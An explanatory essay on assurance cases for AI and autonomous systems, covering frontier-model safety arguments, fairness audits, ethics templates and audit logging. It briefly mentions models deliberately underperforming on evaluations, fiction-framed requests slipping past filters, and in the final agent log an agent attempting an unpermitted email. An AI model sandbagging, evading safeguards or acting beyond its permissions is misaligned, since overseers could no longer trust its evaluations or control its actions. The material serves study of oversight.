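A car that brakes too late is unsafe even if its detector is perfect. SACE, York's companion method to AMLAS, is used to build the safety argument for the whole autonomous system, and it supplies the requirements that AMLAS starts from. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) begin with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They divide this into a claim about operation inside the defined operating context and one about operation outside it.

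To support the claim about the inside, developers first describe the context in detail. An office robot that finds its way by laser may not detect a glass door, so its developers need to record what the doors are made of. Developers of a shuttle bus for a pedestrian area need to distinguish children from adults because they behave differently. The developers then look for hazardous scenarios, each combining a situation, the state of the surroundings and a decision by the system. For example, a car might approach a crossing where a parked van hides a pedestrian, and decide not to slow down. From these scenarios they derive a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave, and pass its requirements down through the design to individual parts.

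No list of scenarios for a city street can be complete. Developers can compare their list with records of real driving, but Hawkins and colleagues also want the system to handle unforeseen events safely.

A conventional safety case can often treat operation outside the agreed conditions as misuse. However, an autonomous car may leave those conditions without anyone deciding that it should, for example when fog forms during a journey. SACE therefore requires developers to assess what could happen outside the agreed conditions and to show that the car detects the boundary and crosses it safely in both directions. They must also define a strategy for minimising risk outside those conditions and show that the car follows it.

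One design combines the trained component with a monitor and simpler, conventional software. The monitor might measure the light level, or check statistically whether the camera images still resemble the training data. When it finds a problem, it transfers control from the trained component to the conventional software, which can do only a few things, such as slow the car and stop at the roadside. Engineers can specify and verify that software in the usual way.

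This design is attractive because nobody has to prove the trained component almost perfect. Suppose the detector becomes unreliable less than once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses fewer than one in 100 of these episodes. If the two fail independently, an unnoticed episode occurs less than once in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, testing the combination directly would take about 300,000 hours without a failure. Supporting the two figures separately would take about 3,000 hours of driving and 300 staged episodes, also without a failure.

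The weak point is again whether the monitor is independent of the detector, because low sun that blinds the detector may also blind a monitor that uses the same camera. The fallback must also be safe, and stopping on a motorway is not always safe. In one of the AMLAS examples, the car hands control back to the driver when the light fades, which works only if the driver is alert and has enough time to react. A monitor that intervenes too readily will also make the car keep stopping unnecessarily.

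### Why a model is safe only in a context

SACE assumes that someone has already decided what "sufficiently safe" means. Habli and colleagues include that decision in their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. Its top level is an ethical argument that weighs safety together with concerns such as privacy and equity. Below that, a system argument similar to SACE shows that the whole system is safe enough by the standard agreed at the top level. The lowest level is an argument about the model, which can use AMLAS if the model has a narrow task. Requirements pass down through the levels and evidence passes up.

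Nobody can therefore complete a safety argument about a model alone. Paterson and colleagues state that safety claims hold only for a particular system, its environment and the hazards present there. Their example is a road-sign detector that might correctly read a sign meant only for vehicles leaving a motorway but place it over the main carriageway, and the car might then stop in fast traffic. The same error would harm nobody if the detector only helped a surveyor count signs.

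The context can also change the model's accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues report that models predicting deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which depend on how many beds are free. A hospital could therefore make a good model unreliable just by changing its admission criteria.

The principle is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot foresee every product that will contain it. A company that builds a medical assistant on such a model can make its own case for that use, but it usually cannot inspect how the model was trained. Some harms depend less on the product. If a model can give an amateur real help with a biological weapon, almost any unrestricted access to it is dangerous. A claim about the model itself would then be useful in many contexts, although it would still rest on assumptions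 about who has access and what else they can obtain.

### Arguing about a general-purpose model

Paterson and colleagues say that their work on AMLAS mainly concerns components such as image classifiers, not large language models. Developers of frontier models have relied largely on two other arguments.

An inability argument supports the claim that the model cannot do the harmful thing. The developer first describes how the harm might happen, for example how someone with little training could use the model to attack a power company's network. It then identifies the steps where the attacker would need help and designs test tasks that stand in for them. If the model fails tasks that are easier than the real steps, the developer infers that it would fail the real steps too.

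Evaluations provide nearly all the evidence for this argument, but they support it only if three other claims hold. The test tasks must be easier than the attack. The testers must have used good tools and enough attempts to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker would. The model must not have underperformed on purpose, which testers of a pedestrian detector do not have to consider.

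The chance of seeing a harmful success depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose the model succeeds at a harmful task once in 1,000 attempts on average, and that attempts are independent. Testers who make 100 attempts have about a 90% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts and can recognise a success has about a 63% chance of finding at least one.

In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that the models of the time lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability evaluations were enough. Such an argument fails once a model shows those capabilities in the evaluations, and AISI expected more advanced models to need other arguments.

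The developer's usual next step is to concede that the model could help with the harm, but argue that refusals, filters, account monitoring and similar safeguards keep the residual risk acceptable. In this argument, capability evaluations show how much damage a user could do if the safeguards failed. A different kind of evaluation, in which hired attackers try to get round the safeguards, shows how much skill and time it takes to defeat them.

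Layers of safeguards, like layers of sensors, can't be assumed to fail independently. A request disguised as fiction might get past two filters at once, in which case the second adds almost no protection. Developers also can't use the argument from layered safeguards, at least in this form, for a model that anyone can download, since users can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it not to refuse.

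*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists sixteen arguments that developers could combine. None earned full marks on all three criteria of practicality, strength and use with very powerful models.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual change. They regard three things as new: developers discover a model's capabilities after training, many tasks have no certified right answer, and an outside supplier may update a model without the system's owner having any say. Their framework classifies claims, arguments and evidence, and provides templates for assembling them. It also has four patterns for recurring problems: discovering capabilities through evaluation, judging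 added risk when there is no certified answer, updating a case after the model changes, and deciding whether a risk is below a threshold.

The framework has been tried on an AI system that evaluates government tenders. No authority can certify the correct score for a bid, so the system's owner may have to argue that it does no worse than the officials who did the job before, which is often the only comparison available. But nobody certified the officials either, and if they favoured large firms, a system that matched them would too. The templates can show a reviewer that the argument assumes the old standard was good enough, but the reviewer still has to decide whether it was.

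### What the safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues object mainly to cases that justify only a finished model. They want developers to start before training by identifying hazards, estimating the risk from each and deciding how much risk to accept. A developer worried about weapons might then change the training data or fine-tuning, or even decide against an architecture whose reasoning nobody could follow.

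A later frontier paper, by Hilton and colleagues, proposes separate cases for separate phases, including one for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Feakins and colleagues object that this hides how the phases affect one another. They also dispute what they see as an implication of the paper, that arguments from a developer's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a careful organisation matters more when a model is powerful and nobody fully understands it.

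The frontier authors answer some of this in their own papers. Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their framework to deployment decisions, and noted that developers could adapt it to decisions about whether to continue training. Hilton and colleagues discuss risk assessment and steps during development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge these passages but find them too thin, and do not accept that deployment can be treated separately from training.

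Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers should read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This objection is less persuasive than their others, because neither point shows that reading the two together would do harm. Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from the older tradition, recommend countercases for much the same purpose.

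Lee and colleagues give one reason frontier developers rely so heavily on late testing. An engine's designers can predict much of its behavior from the design, while a model's developers often learn what it can do only by trying it. This makes late testing unavoidable, but developers should still explain their earlier choices. If a developer removes material about weapons from the training data, it should state in its assurance case what it removed and why it expected this to help. Only tests of the trained model can show whether the removal helped.

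## Can fairness and respect for people be argued in the same way as safety?

In the benefits example, the city's auditors found that the model had wrongly flagged 18 of 600 sound applications, which supported the claim that it flags at most 5% of them. The auditors also know which of two groups each applicant belongs to. The model had wrongly flagged 8 of the 400 sound applications from group A (2%) and 10 of the 200 from group B (5%).

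The city's case includes another claim, that the two rates differ by no more than 2 points. The audit found a gap of 3 points, but two samples can differ by chance even if the model treats both groups alike. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 6.3 points. A true gap of 1 point would be consistent with the audit, and so would a gap of 6. The city has therefore not shown equal treatment within 2 points, and a critic could not use these figures to prove discrimination either.

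The formula is rough when the counts are as small as 8 and 10. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives an interval of about 0.05 to 7.1 points, which just excludes zero. Someone who cared only about whether the interval contains zero could pick the method that gave the answer they wanted. The 2-point claim fails under both methods. Even a proven gap might not settle the legal question, because in many countries the answer also depends on whether the city can justify the difference.

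A bigger audit would narrow the interval. If both true rates were 3%, about 560 people per group would narrow it to plus or minus 2 points. That sample would still be too small, because the interval would stay within the limit only if the audit found no gap at all. Even if the model treated the groups identically, the city would need about 1,530 people per group to have an 80% chance of supporting its claim. Only a third of the sound applications came from group B, so the auditors should draw a separate sample from each group.

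The statistics are the same as for a safety claim, but good results for group A can't make up for bad results for group B. For group B alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.4% to 9.0%, so the audit does not show that the model flags at most 5% of that group's sound applications. Somebody also had to choose which groups to compare and set the largest acceptable gap at 2 points, because an audit can't determine either.

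### Who gains and who bears the risk

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) proposes a template called PRAISE for arguing about such decisions. Its top claim is that using a particular system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable. The paper defines use as acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. The word "reasonably" is needed because anyone can object to anything. The definition comes from the social contract tradition in philosophy, in which an arrangement is justified if free and equal people would agree to it.

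The justice claim, directly below the top claim, is that the benefits, the tolerable residual risks and the tolerable constraints on people's autonomy are distributed equitably. Here, a distribution is equitable, though not necessarily equal, if it takes account of existing injustices and treats people fairly in light of them.

Three other claims support the one about justice: that the system benefits people, does them no unjustified harm, and does not unduly restrict their control over their own lives. The four principles behind these claims come from medical ethics. Porter and colleagues add transparency, which gives reviewers the information they need to judge the other claims.

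To support the claim about benefits, a team lists the groups that might gain, estimates how likely each benefit is and how much it matters to the group, and plans how to monitor it. The team treats risks in much the same way. For autonomy, it checks that the system does not manipulate or misinform people, that the system responds to considerations they would endorse, that they have given informed consent, and that they can physically stop the system. The team records the results in three matrices, one each for benefits, residual risks and constraints on autonomy. Porter and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary driverless taxi service from a city's main railway station. The table combines parts of the three matrices for that service.

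| Group | Benefits | Residual risks | Constraints on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury; loss of privacy to the cameras | The taxi may pick up a drunken party that a woman travelling alone at night would refuse |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, especially if the training images include few people like them; being filmed | Pressure to change their daily habits; a regulator may have to consent for them |
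| Human taxi drivers | None, unless somebody offers retraining or other work | Loss of their jobs | As for other people on the same streets |
| Operator | Income | Lawsuits, damage to its reputation | Not in this matrix, which covers people near the taxis and some workers |

The justice argument uses all three matrices. No group may bear only risk, so the taxi drivers must receive some benefit or meaningful compensation. If pedestrians bear a risk and gain very little, the decision-makers must give them more benefit or compensate them too. No one who bears a risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained. If the team cannot remove these problems by changing the taxis, the service or the streets, Porter and colleagues assume that deployment would be unacceptable. A service could therefore be unacceptable even if it had fewer accidents than human drivers.

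The team then considers whether the service would entrench inequalities. For instance, wheelchair users may be unable to board the taxis, or poorer residents may have to go further to find affordable transport.

Finally, the team and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, discuss what remains. They use a version of reflective equilibrium, the method by which the philosopher John Rawls derived principles of justice. They go back and forth between their intuitive judgements, ethical principles, and technical, financial and legal facts, adjusting the plan as they go. For example, residents may feel that they are accepting traffic risks in exchange for clean air that nobody has measured. Porter and colleagues quote a principle that supports the residents: "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". The council might then agree to publish air quality data and reconsider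 the service if pollution exceeds an agreed threshold. The discussion ends when everyone can endorse the result without accepting an unpalatable compromise.

Porter and colleagues recognise that a rich operator could dominate such a meeting. They want the most vulnerable groups to be well represented, and they want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on what everyone could accept.

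Whether a system breaks the ban on groups that bear only risk depends on how the team defines the groups. If flagging lets the city's staff pay everyone else sooner, honest applicants as a group get something in return for the risk of delay. But the 18 people whom the model wrongly flagged got only the delay. The ban can't apply to every group that somebody could define afterwards, or no system that makes mistakes would pass. The team therefore has to decide how to divide people into groups, and if it treated groups A and B as one, the case would no longer show the gap between them.

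PRAISE was also untested when Porter and colleagues published it. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure psychological harm, lost privacy or constraints on autonomy, or how much of each is tolerable. The BIG argument, which also starts from an ethical argument, faces the same problem.

### Building the case from the project up

Christopher Burr and David Leslie, of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, propose a method called ethical assurance, which starts from the project rather than a fixed template. At each stage of design, development and deployment, the team discusses with the people affected what principles such as fairness and explainability require. It then uses its decisions and actions as material for the assurance case.

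At the design stage, the city would ask whether a flag has to delay payment at all. During development, the team might find that past investigators had mostly checked people in group B, so the training records contain more of that group's errors. At deployment, the city would have to decide what to tell a flagged applicant and how she can complain. An audit of the finished model might reveal the gap between the groups, but not these causes or what to do about them.

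A careful team can still build a model with a gap of 5 points, so the city needs the audit as well as evidence about the process. The two approaches overlap in practice, since Porter and colleagues expect affected people to help complete their template and perhaps change it.

The *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York, is an open-source tool for building such cases as diagrams. The Institute's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* uses it in two case studies whose goal is "fairness and health equity".

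### From a norm to a rule that software can check

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for turning principles such as privacy into rules that a robot can follow. Its example is a robot that helps people dress at home. The robot has cameras and voice recognition, receives data from the user's smart watch, and can open and close the curtains.

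Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers first choose the relevant social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, then replace each abstract principle with something the robot can act on. For example, following the user's instructions stands in for autonomy, and keeping her out of sight while she is undressed stands in for part of privacy. Townsend and colleagues don't claim that such rules cover all of privacy.

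The group might start with the rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. Then someone points out that she may be undressed, so they add an exception under which the robot refuses and explains why. But a refusal could upset her badly, so they add another exception for when she is highly distressed. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with deadlines.

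| When the user asks the robot to open the curtains | What the robot must do | What the rule puts first |
|---|---|---|
| She is dressed | Open them within 60 seconds | Autonomy |
| She is not fully dressed, and her distress is no more than medium | Refuse within 30 seconds | Privacy |
| She is not fully dressed, and her distress is above medium | Open them within 60 seconds | Preventing psychological harm |

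Each row contains a moral judgement. Reasonable people could reverse the last one, since someone in great distress may be unable to decide whether the neighbours should see her. Townsend and colleagues let the people consulted decide which value matters most in the situation, and accept that some disagreements will remain.

Even the word "unless" needs an exact meaning. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), which uses the same curtain rule, points out that reading "unless" as the logical "or" causes inconsistencies.

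Once the rules are precise, software can check them for conflicts. In *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023) describe a dressing robot with one rule that requires it to open the curtains within three seconds of a request and another that forbids this if the user is undressed. The program follows the events in order. If the user makes the request, is undressed, and three seconds pass, the robot must not wait any longer or open the curtains, so the program reports a conflict. It found four conflicting pairs among the nine rules in the first version for this robot.

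For the 2025 study, experts wrote 21 rules for the dressing robot. The software found three conflicts, which arose because experts had used different names for the robot's capabilities when writing the same rule, not because they disagreed about values. Removing conflicts and redundancies left 16 rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues then checked a model of the robot's design against the five rules that applied to it and found that the design broke one.

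Under that rule, if the robot abandoned dressing the user, she had two minutes to agree to try again before it called for support. The engineers had also required a support call to go through within one minute if she fell. The design could not satisfy both requirements if she fell and the robot abandoned dressing her. The software can find this conflict, but people have to decide which requirement to change. A domain expert decided that one minute was too strict, so the design had to change. A user who had fallen might have preferred to change the two-minute rule instead.

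Rules can also be consistent but bad. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a home-help robot that must call emergency support when it finds the user on the floor, unless she does not assent. An unconscious user cannot assent, so the robot could never call for help when she is unconscious. A checking tool can detect this problem if somebody first specifies that the robot must be able to help an unresponsive person. The solution was to forbid the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent, but the robot then needs a way to tell whether she is responsive.

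A successful check is useful evidence for a claim about autonomy or privacy, but it covers only a model of the design, in which "undressed" and "distressed" are values the robot can look up. In a real home, the robot may have to infer distress from the user's face, voice and heart rate. If the trained component misses distress in people who show it quietly, the robot will wrongly refuse to open the curtains even though it follows its rule exactly. This may happen more often to some groups of users than others, so the developers need to compare error rates by group, as the city does.

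### Who decides what counts as equitable?

The most serious objection to all these methods is that they make a political choice look like a technical one. If the city had set its limit at 8 points instead of 2, the same audit would have supported its claim under either statistical method. The city could also have divided the rates instead of subtracting them, and reported that sound applicants in group B were 2.5 times as likely to be flagged.

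Some definitions of fairness also conflict with each other. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with 50 faulty applications in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, the model flags 60% of the faulty applications and 2% of the sound ones. This produces 30 correct flags and 19 wrong ones in group A, and 120 correct and 16 wrong in group B. The model is fair if fairness means that people with sound applications run the same risk of a flag in both groups. It is unfair if flags must be equally reliable, because 39% of the flags in group A are wrong, compared with 12% in group B. The city could make flags in group B as unreliable as those in group A without changing the 2% rate, but only by catching 25 of group B's faulty applications instead of 120. Statistics cannot determine whether that would be fairer. Amsterdam faced a similar kind of choice with its welfare model.

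Porter and colleagues present PRAISE as an aid to human judgement, not a checklist. Townsend and colleagues doubt that giving a moral question to a machine would resolve it, because people would then argue about the machine's legitimacy.

Defenders can reply that the choice exists anyway and that an assurance case exposes it to challenge, which is a good answer to the charge that the choice is hidden. A city that said only that its model was fair would still have chosen some groups and some tolerance, perhaps without noticing. Once it has written down "groups A and B, within 2 points", a lawyer for the applicants can ask why the limit is not 1 point, or why nobody compared disabled applicants with others. *More than a checklist exercise*, an article about the Turing platform from the London Office of Technology and Innovation, describes how teams can publish their cases there for stakeholders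 and users to see.

This reply is weaker for people who cannot change the choice. Applicants waiting for money are unlikely to study an argument diagram, and the city can read their objections and do nothing. The definition of "ethically acceptable" in PRAISE can even make objections easier to dismiss. If a taxi driver rejects the driverless service, the team may conclude that his objection is not reasonable. An independent ethicist might disagree, but somebody has to appoint and pay the ethicist.

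The reply also fails for anyone the case leaves out, because a critic who can dispute a figure in a matrix may not notice a missing row. Porter and colleagues themselves ask whether a case should include the miners who supply the minerals, the workers who label the images, and future generations. They warn that limiting the scope to keep the work manageable could become "wilful myopia".

Sometimes the people involved fully understand the choice and still disagree. Calinescu and colleagues list this as an open problem, and say that cancelling a project because its stakeholders cannot agree counts as a good outcome. This would give objectors real influence only if the developer or the city is willing to cancel. The elected council could at least choose the groups and the limit itself, in public and before the audit. Voters could then remove the people who made the choice, which they cannot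 do with a project team.

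## How is a system designed so that its decisions can be reviewed later?

An applicant whose benefit payment is late wants to know why the city delayed it and whether the city was entitled to do so. The city's audit of 600 files is little help to her. To answer her, the city needs a record of her case, so it has to decide what to record before the model flags anyone.

The reviewability framework of Cobbe and colleagues is a method for making that choice. They follow the political scientist Mark Bovens, who argues that accountability needs both someone who gives an account and a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can question the account and impose consequences.

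### What a judge asks about a decision

The framework comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. In a judicial review, the judge asks whether the body had the legal power to decide as it did, followed a fair procedure, considered everything the law required and ignored what was irrelevant. It normally doesn't matter whether the judge would have made the same decision. A decision can be unlawful because no reasonable official could have made it, but that is hard to prove. When an applicant wins, the court usually cancels the decision and the body decides again, sometimes with the same result.

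This approach suits automated decisions because the right answer is often unknown. A judge who cannot tell whether an application is fraudulent can still find that the city used another person's income figures, or that its staff treated every flag as final. The approach cannot replace the audit of error rates, because a city could follow a proper procedure in every case and still delay payment to too many honest people.

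Cobbe and colleagues extend this approach to companies, but they borrow only the practice of examining the whole process, not the legal standards for public bodies.

### Why explaining the model is not enough

Much research on accountability tries to explain why a model produced a particular output. For the applicant whose payment was delayed, an explanation might be that her score rose mainly because her declared income did not match her employer's figures. Even if that were true, she could not learn from it whether the employer's figures were right, who decided that such a score should delay a payment, or whether an official looked at her file before the delay.

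Explanations can also shift the work of understanding and challenging models onto members of the public. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that people should have to do this, particularly when they have little choice about being subject to the models.

Jenna Burrell identified three kinds of opacity, which Cobbe and colleagues apply to the whole decision-making process. A supplier may keep its model secret for commercial reasons (intentional opacity), readers may lack the technical knowledge to understand it (illiterate opacity), and the model may work in a way that even experts cannot follow (intrinsic opacity). Explanations of models mostly address the last two.

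Cobbe and colleagues also describe unwitting opacity, which occurs when people fail to record something because they do not realise that it matters. A manager who lowers the threshold for flags during a phone call may have nothing to hide, but if nobody writes down the change, there is no record that a court could order the city to disclose. Focusing on the model can make this worse by drawing attention away from such decisions.

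Too much information also causes opacity. An organisation may bury the important facts in thousands of pages on purpose (strategic opacity) or by accident, because it never considered what its readers needed (inadvertent opacity).

### What to record, and when

To avoid recording too little or too much, Cobbe and colleagues set four tests for a record. It must be relevant to the questions the likely forum will ask. It must be accurate, which also means complete and representative. A log that omits every case in which staff overruled the model would be misleading even if each line were true. The record must also be proportionate, with no more detail than the review needs. Lastly, it must be comprehensible to its readers. A judge cannot use a score of 0.76 unless the record also gives the threshold and explains what the score measures.

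The framework divides the process into four stages. The table applies them to the city.

| Stage | What happens | What the city would record |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The city defines the problem, considers the likely effects and chooses a supplier | Why it wants a model; the alternatives it rejected; legal advice; expected effects on applicants; its contractual right to see the supplier's records |
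| Model building | The team collects and prepares data, then trains and tests models | Where the data came from; what the team removed or relabelled; why it chose this model; test results for each group |
| Decision-making | The city puts the model into use, staff act on the flags, and applicants feel the effects | Versions and thresholds; instructions to staff; a record of each case; delays and appeals |
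| Investigation | Auditors, managers or courts examine the system or a single case | What they asked for and received; what they found; what the city changed |

The early stages affect what the city can find out later. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not get information about how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and its intellectual property was protected. A city that wants access to its supplier's records should therefore ask for it before signing the contract.

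Reviewers can use records of how a model was built to explain a pattern that no individual file would reveal. For example, a note on how past investigators chose whom to check would point a reviewer to one possible cause of the gap between groups A and B.

### The record of one flagged application

Suppose the delayed applicant appeals. A useful record of her case might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
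|---|---|
| Application | No. 48213, received 3 March, scored 4 March at 09:12 |
| Inputs | Household of three; declared income £1,240 a month; income from employer's filings £2,480 |
| Model and data | Model 3.2; training data set 7; version 5.1 of the program that prepares the inputs |
| Threshold | Flag at 0.70 or above; lowered from 0.80 on 12 January by the head of benefits "to catch more errors" |
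| Output | Score 0.76, so the model flagged the application |
| What the official saw | A "high risk" banner and the two income totals, but neither the score nor the separate filings |
| What the official did | Opened the file for 40 seconds on 5 March, confirmed the flag and held the payment; gave no reason |
| Legal basis | The rule that lets the city require proof of income when it has reason to doubt a claim |
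| Notice and appeal | Letter sent 6 March; appeal received 20 March with payslips showing £1,240; city paid on 2 April |

The reviewer follows the payslips to the employer's filings and finds that the employer reported the same month's wages twice. The model had used an incorrect income, and the official could not see the two identical filings that would have revealed the mistake. In forty seconds, an official may notice that two totals differ but probably can't find out why.

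The record also raises a legal question that no explanation of the model could answer. The city may require proof when it has reason to doubt a claim, and a court might have to decide whether a score of 0.76 is such a reason. The city might have had a better defence if the official had written down her own reason.

Engineers naturally log what the model received and produced, but they may not think to save the screen that the official saw. They may also forget the history of the threshold, because it usually belongs to no individual case. That history matters here because the old threshold would not have flagged this application. If the auditors drew their 600 files before 12 January, their finding of 3.0% applies to the old threshold, not the one now in use.

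### Versions, replay and logs that reveal tampering

Most organisations have some of the information needed to review a decision, but not in one place. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had been given, and who had approved it. In many real deployments, they would have to search through experiment records, configuration files and emails.

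Ojewale and colleagues propose a single chronological log that combines technical events with human decisions. When somebody approves a model, waives a control or vouches for a data set, the log records who did so, why, and for which uses. Every entry carries identifiers for the relevant model, data and deployment, so a reviewer can retrieve the history of any of them. An organisation could also require an approval to appear in the log before each deployment. The team has built a small open-source program to show that developers can add such a log with few changes to their code, but has not yet tested whether investigators find the log useful.

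A name such as "model 3.2" is not enough to identify a version, because somebody could change the file and keep the name. A hash, which is a short string computed from a file of any length, is safer. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same one. If the city logs the hash of its model with each decision, a reviewer can check that she has the right file.

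The reviewer can then replay the decision by running the saved model on the saved inputs. Suppose she gets 0.76 again, which supports the record. She then changes the employer's figure to £1,240, and the score falls to 0.41. The duplicate filing therefore caused the higher score. Ojewale and colleagues caution that a log shows the order of events but not their causes. Replay can test causes inside the software, but the reviewer will have to ask the official why she spent only 40 seconds on the file.

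Some systems cannot replay a decision because they use random numbers and do not save them. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016) discusses the American diversity visa lottery, which takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system. Anyone who runs the program again gets different winners, so nobody can confirm from the code that the official result was honest. The results first announced for the 2012 lottery were wrong because of programming errors and lax management. The paper recommends generating all the random numbers from one saved starting value, or seed. Outsiders should help choose the seed, so that officials cannot keep rerunning the program until the people they favour win.

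Language models usually generate text partly at random, and a supplier may withdraw an old version. A city that depends on such a model should save each output in full when the model produces it, because the city may be unable to reproduce it later.

Replay is worth little if somebody can quietly edit the record. Ojewale and colleagues therefore link the entries in a chain. If eᵢ is an entry and H is the hash function, the log stores

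hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

with each entry, so every hash depends on all the entries before it. If someone changes 40 seconds to 12 minutes in entry 5,000, its hash no longer matches the one stored there. Recalculating that hash only moves the mismatch to entry 5,001.

A person who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last week's entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks correct. The organisation can guard against this by regularly giving the latest hash to an outside party, such as the external timestamping service that Ojewale and colleagues suggest. If the city sent its latest hash to an independent auditor every night, it could not rewrite Monday's entries on Wednesday without contradicting the auditor's copy.

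The chain protects only what people record in it, so an official can still enter a false reason, and an event that nobody logs leaves no visible gap. Even a complete and accurate trail may not justify a decision. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) notes that one engineering standard defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish relationships between items such as requirements and tests. A log can link the lower threshold to the head of benefits' approval, but somebody still has to judge whether wanting to catch more errors was a good enough reason.

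### Proving that a secret rule was followed

The city might not want to publish its model, because dishonest applicants could learn how to avoid a flag. Kroll and colleagues propose a way to prove that the city applied one fixed rule to everyone without revealing the rule. They call this property procedural regularity.

The first step is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before any applications arrive, the city combines its rule y with a long random number r and publishes

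C = H(y, r)

The city cannot later substitute another rule, because it would not match C. Readers also cannot work out the rule from C as long as r stays secret. If the hash did not include r and the rule were only a threshold between 0.00 and 1.00, anyone could hash all 101 possible values and see which one matched.

For each application, the city also commits to the inputs x and the outcome z. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true but reveals nothing else. This proof shows that f(x, y) = z, meaning that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome. Because every proof refers to the same C, applicants know that the city used the same rule for all of them. If a court later orders the city to reveal the rule, the judge's expert can recalculate C to confirm that the rule is the original one.

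*Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) applies the original scheme to a tax authority with a secret income threshold for extra scrutiny. The scheme had a flaw that let a taxpayer falsely accuse the authority of cheating. In one of the paper's two repairs, the taxpayer signs her own commitment to the figures she submits, which leaves evidence of what she sent. Software proved that both repairs work, taking about two hours for one and half an hour for the other. The authority can still stall the process, and whoever judges a dispute sometimes needs an independent way to find out whether the result was correct.

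None of this would have helped the delayed applicant, because the city applied its fixed rule correctly to a false income figure. A rule that treated group B unfairly could also pass, as long as the city applied it consistently. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. Their technique can prove further properties, such as that an outcome would be the same if the applicant's sex were different, but only if somebody defines the property precisely.

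Producing the proofs for large models takes a lot of computation. *zkComposer* (2026) reports a test of an existing proof system in which a proof for 64 tokens, or pieces of words, took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as generating the response. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes nearly 15 minutes. Checking a finished proof takes little computation, but the supplier has to pay for producing it. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found that none offered such proofs as a product, although researchers have demonstrated them for small models.

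*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that is faster than a full proof but proves less. The supplier commits to all the intermediate values in a calculation, then reveals only some of them for checking. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof took 388 seconds. The method assumes that the revealed values would differ noticeably if the supplier had used another model.

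For a benefits office, a commitment without the proofs may be the best trade-off. It costs almost nothing, and an auditor with confidential access to the model can replay a sample of decisions. Applicants would then have to trust the auditor, which the full scheme is meant to avoid, but the auditor could also notice a duplicate filing.

### Records for AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal. It may consult several databases and delegate work to other agents before an official sees anything. A record of only the first request and the final answer would leave out most of the steps in between.

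*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a companion report on agents, which recommends that reviewers be able to establish which agent did what, for whom and with whose permission. If agents, instead of a fixed program, had gathered the applicant's income for the model, their log might contain these entries.

| Step | Called from | Action | Permission | Result |
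|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake officer | Asks the case agent to prepare application 48213 | Read and complete this file | Task begins |
| 2 | Step 1 | Case agent asks the records agent for February's wages | Read this applicant's wage records until 17:00 | Records agent accepts |
| 3 | Step 2 | Records agent searches the wage database | The same, for February only | Two filings of £1,240 |
| 4 | Step 1 | Case agent enters an income of £2,480 | Complete this file | Entry saved |
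| 5 | Step 1 | Case agent tries to email the employer | None | Access control blocks the email |

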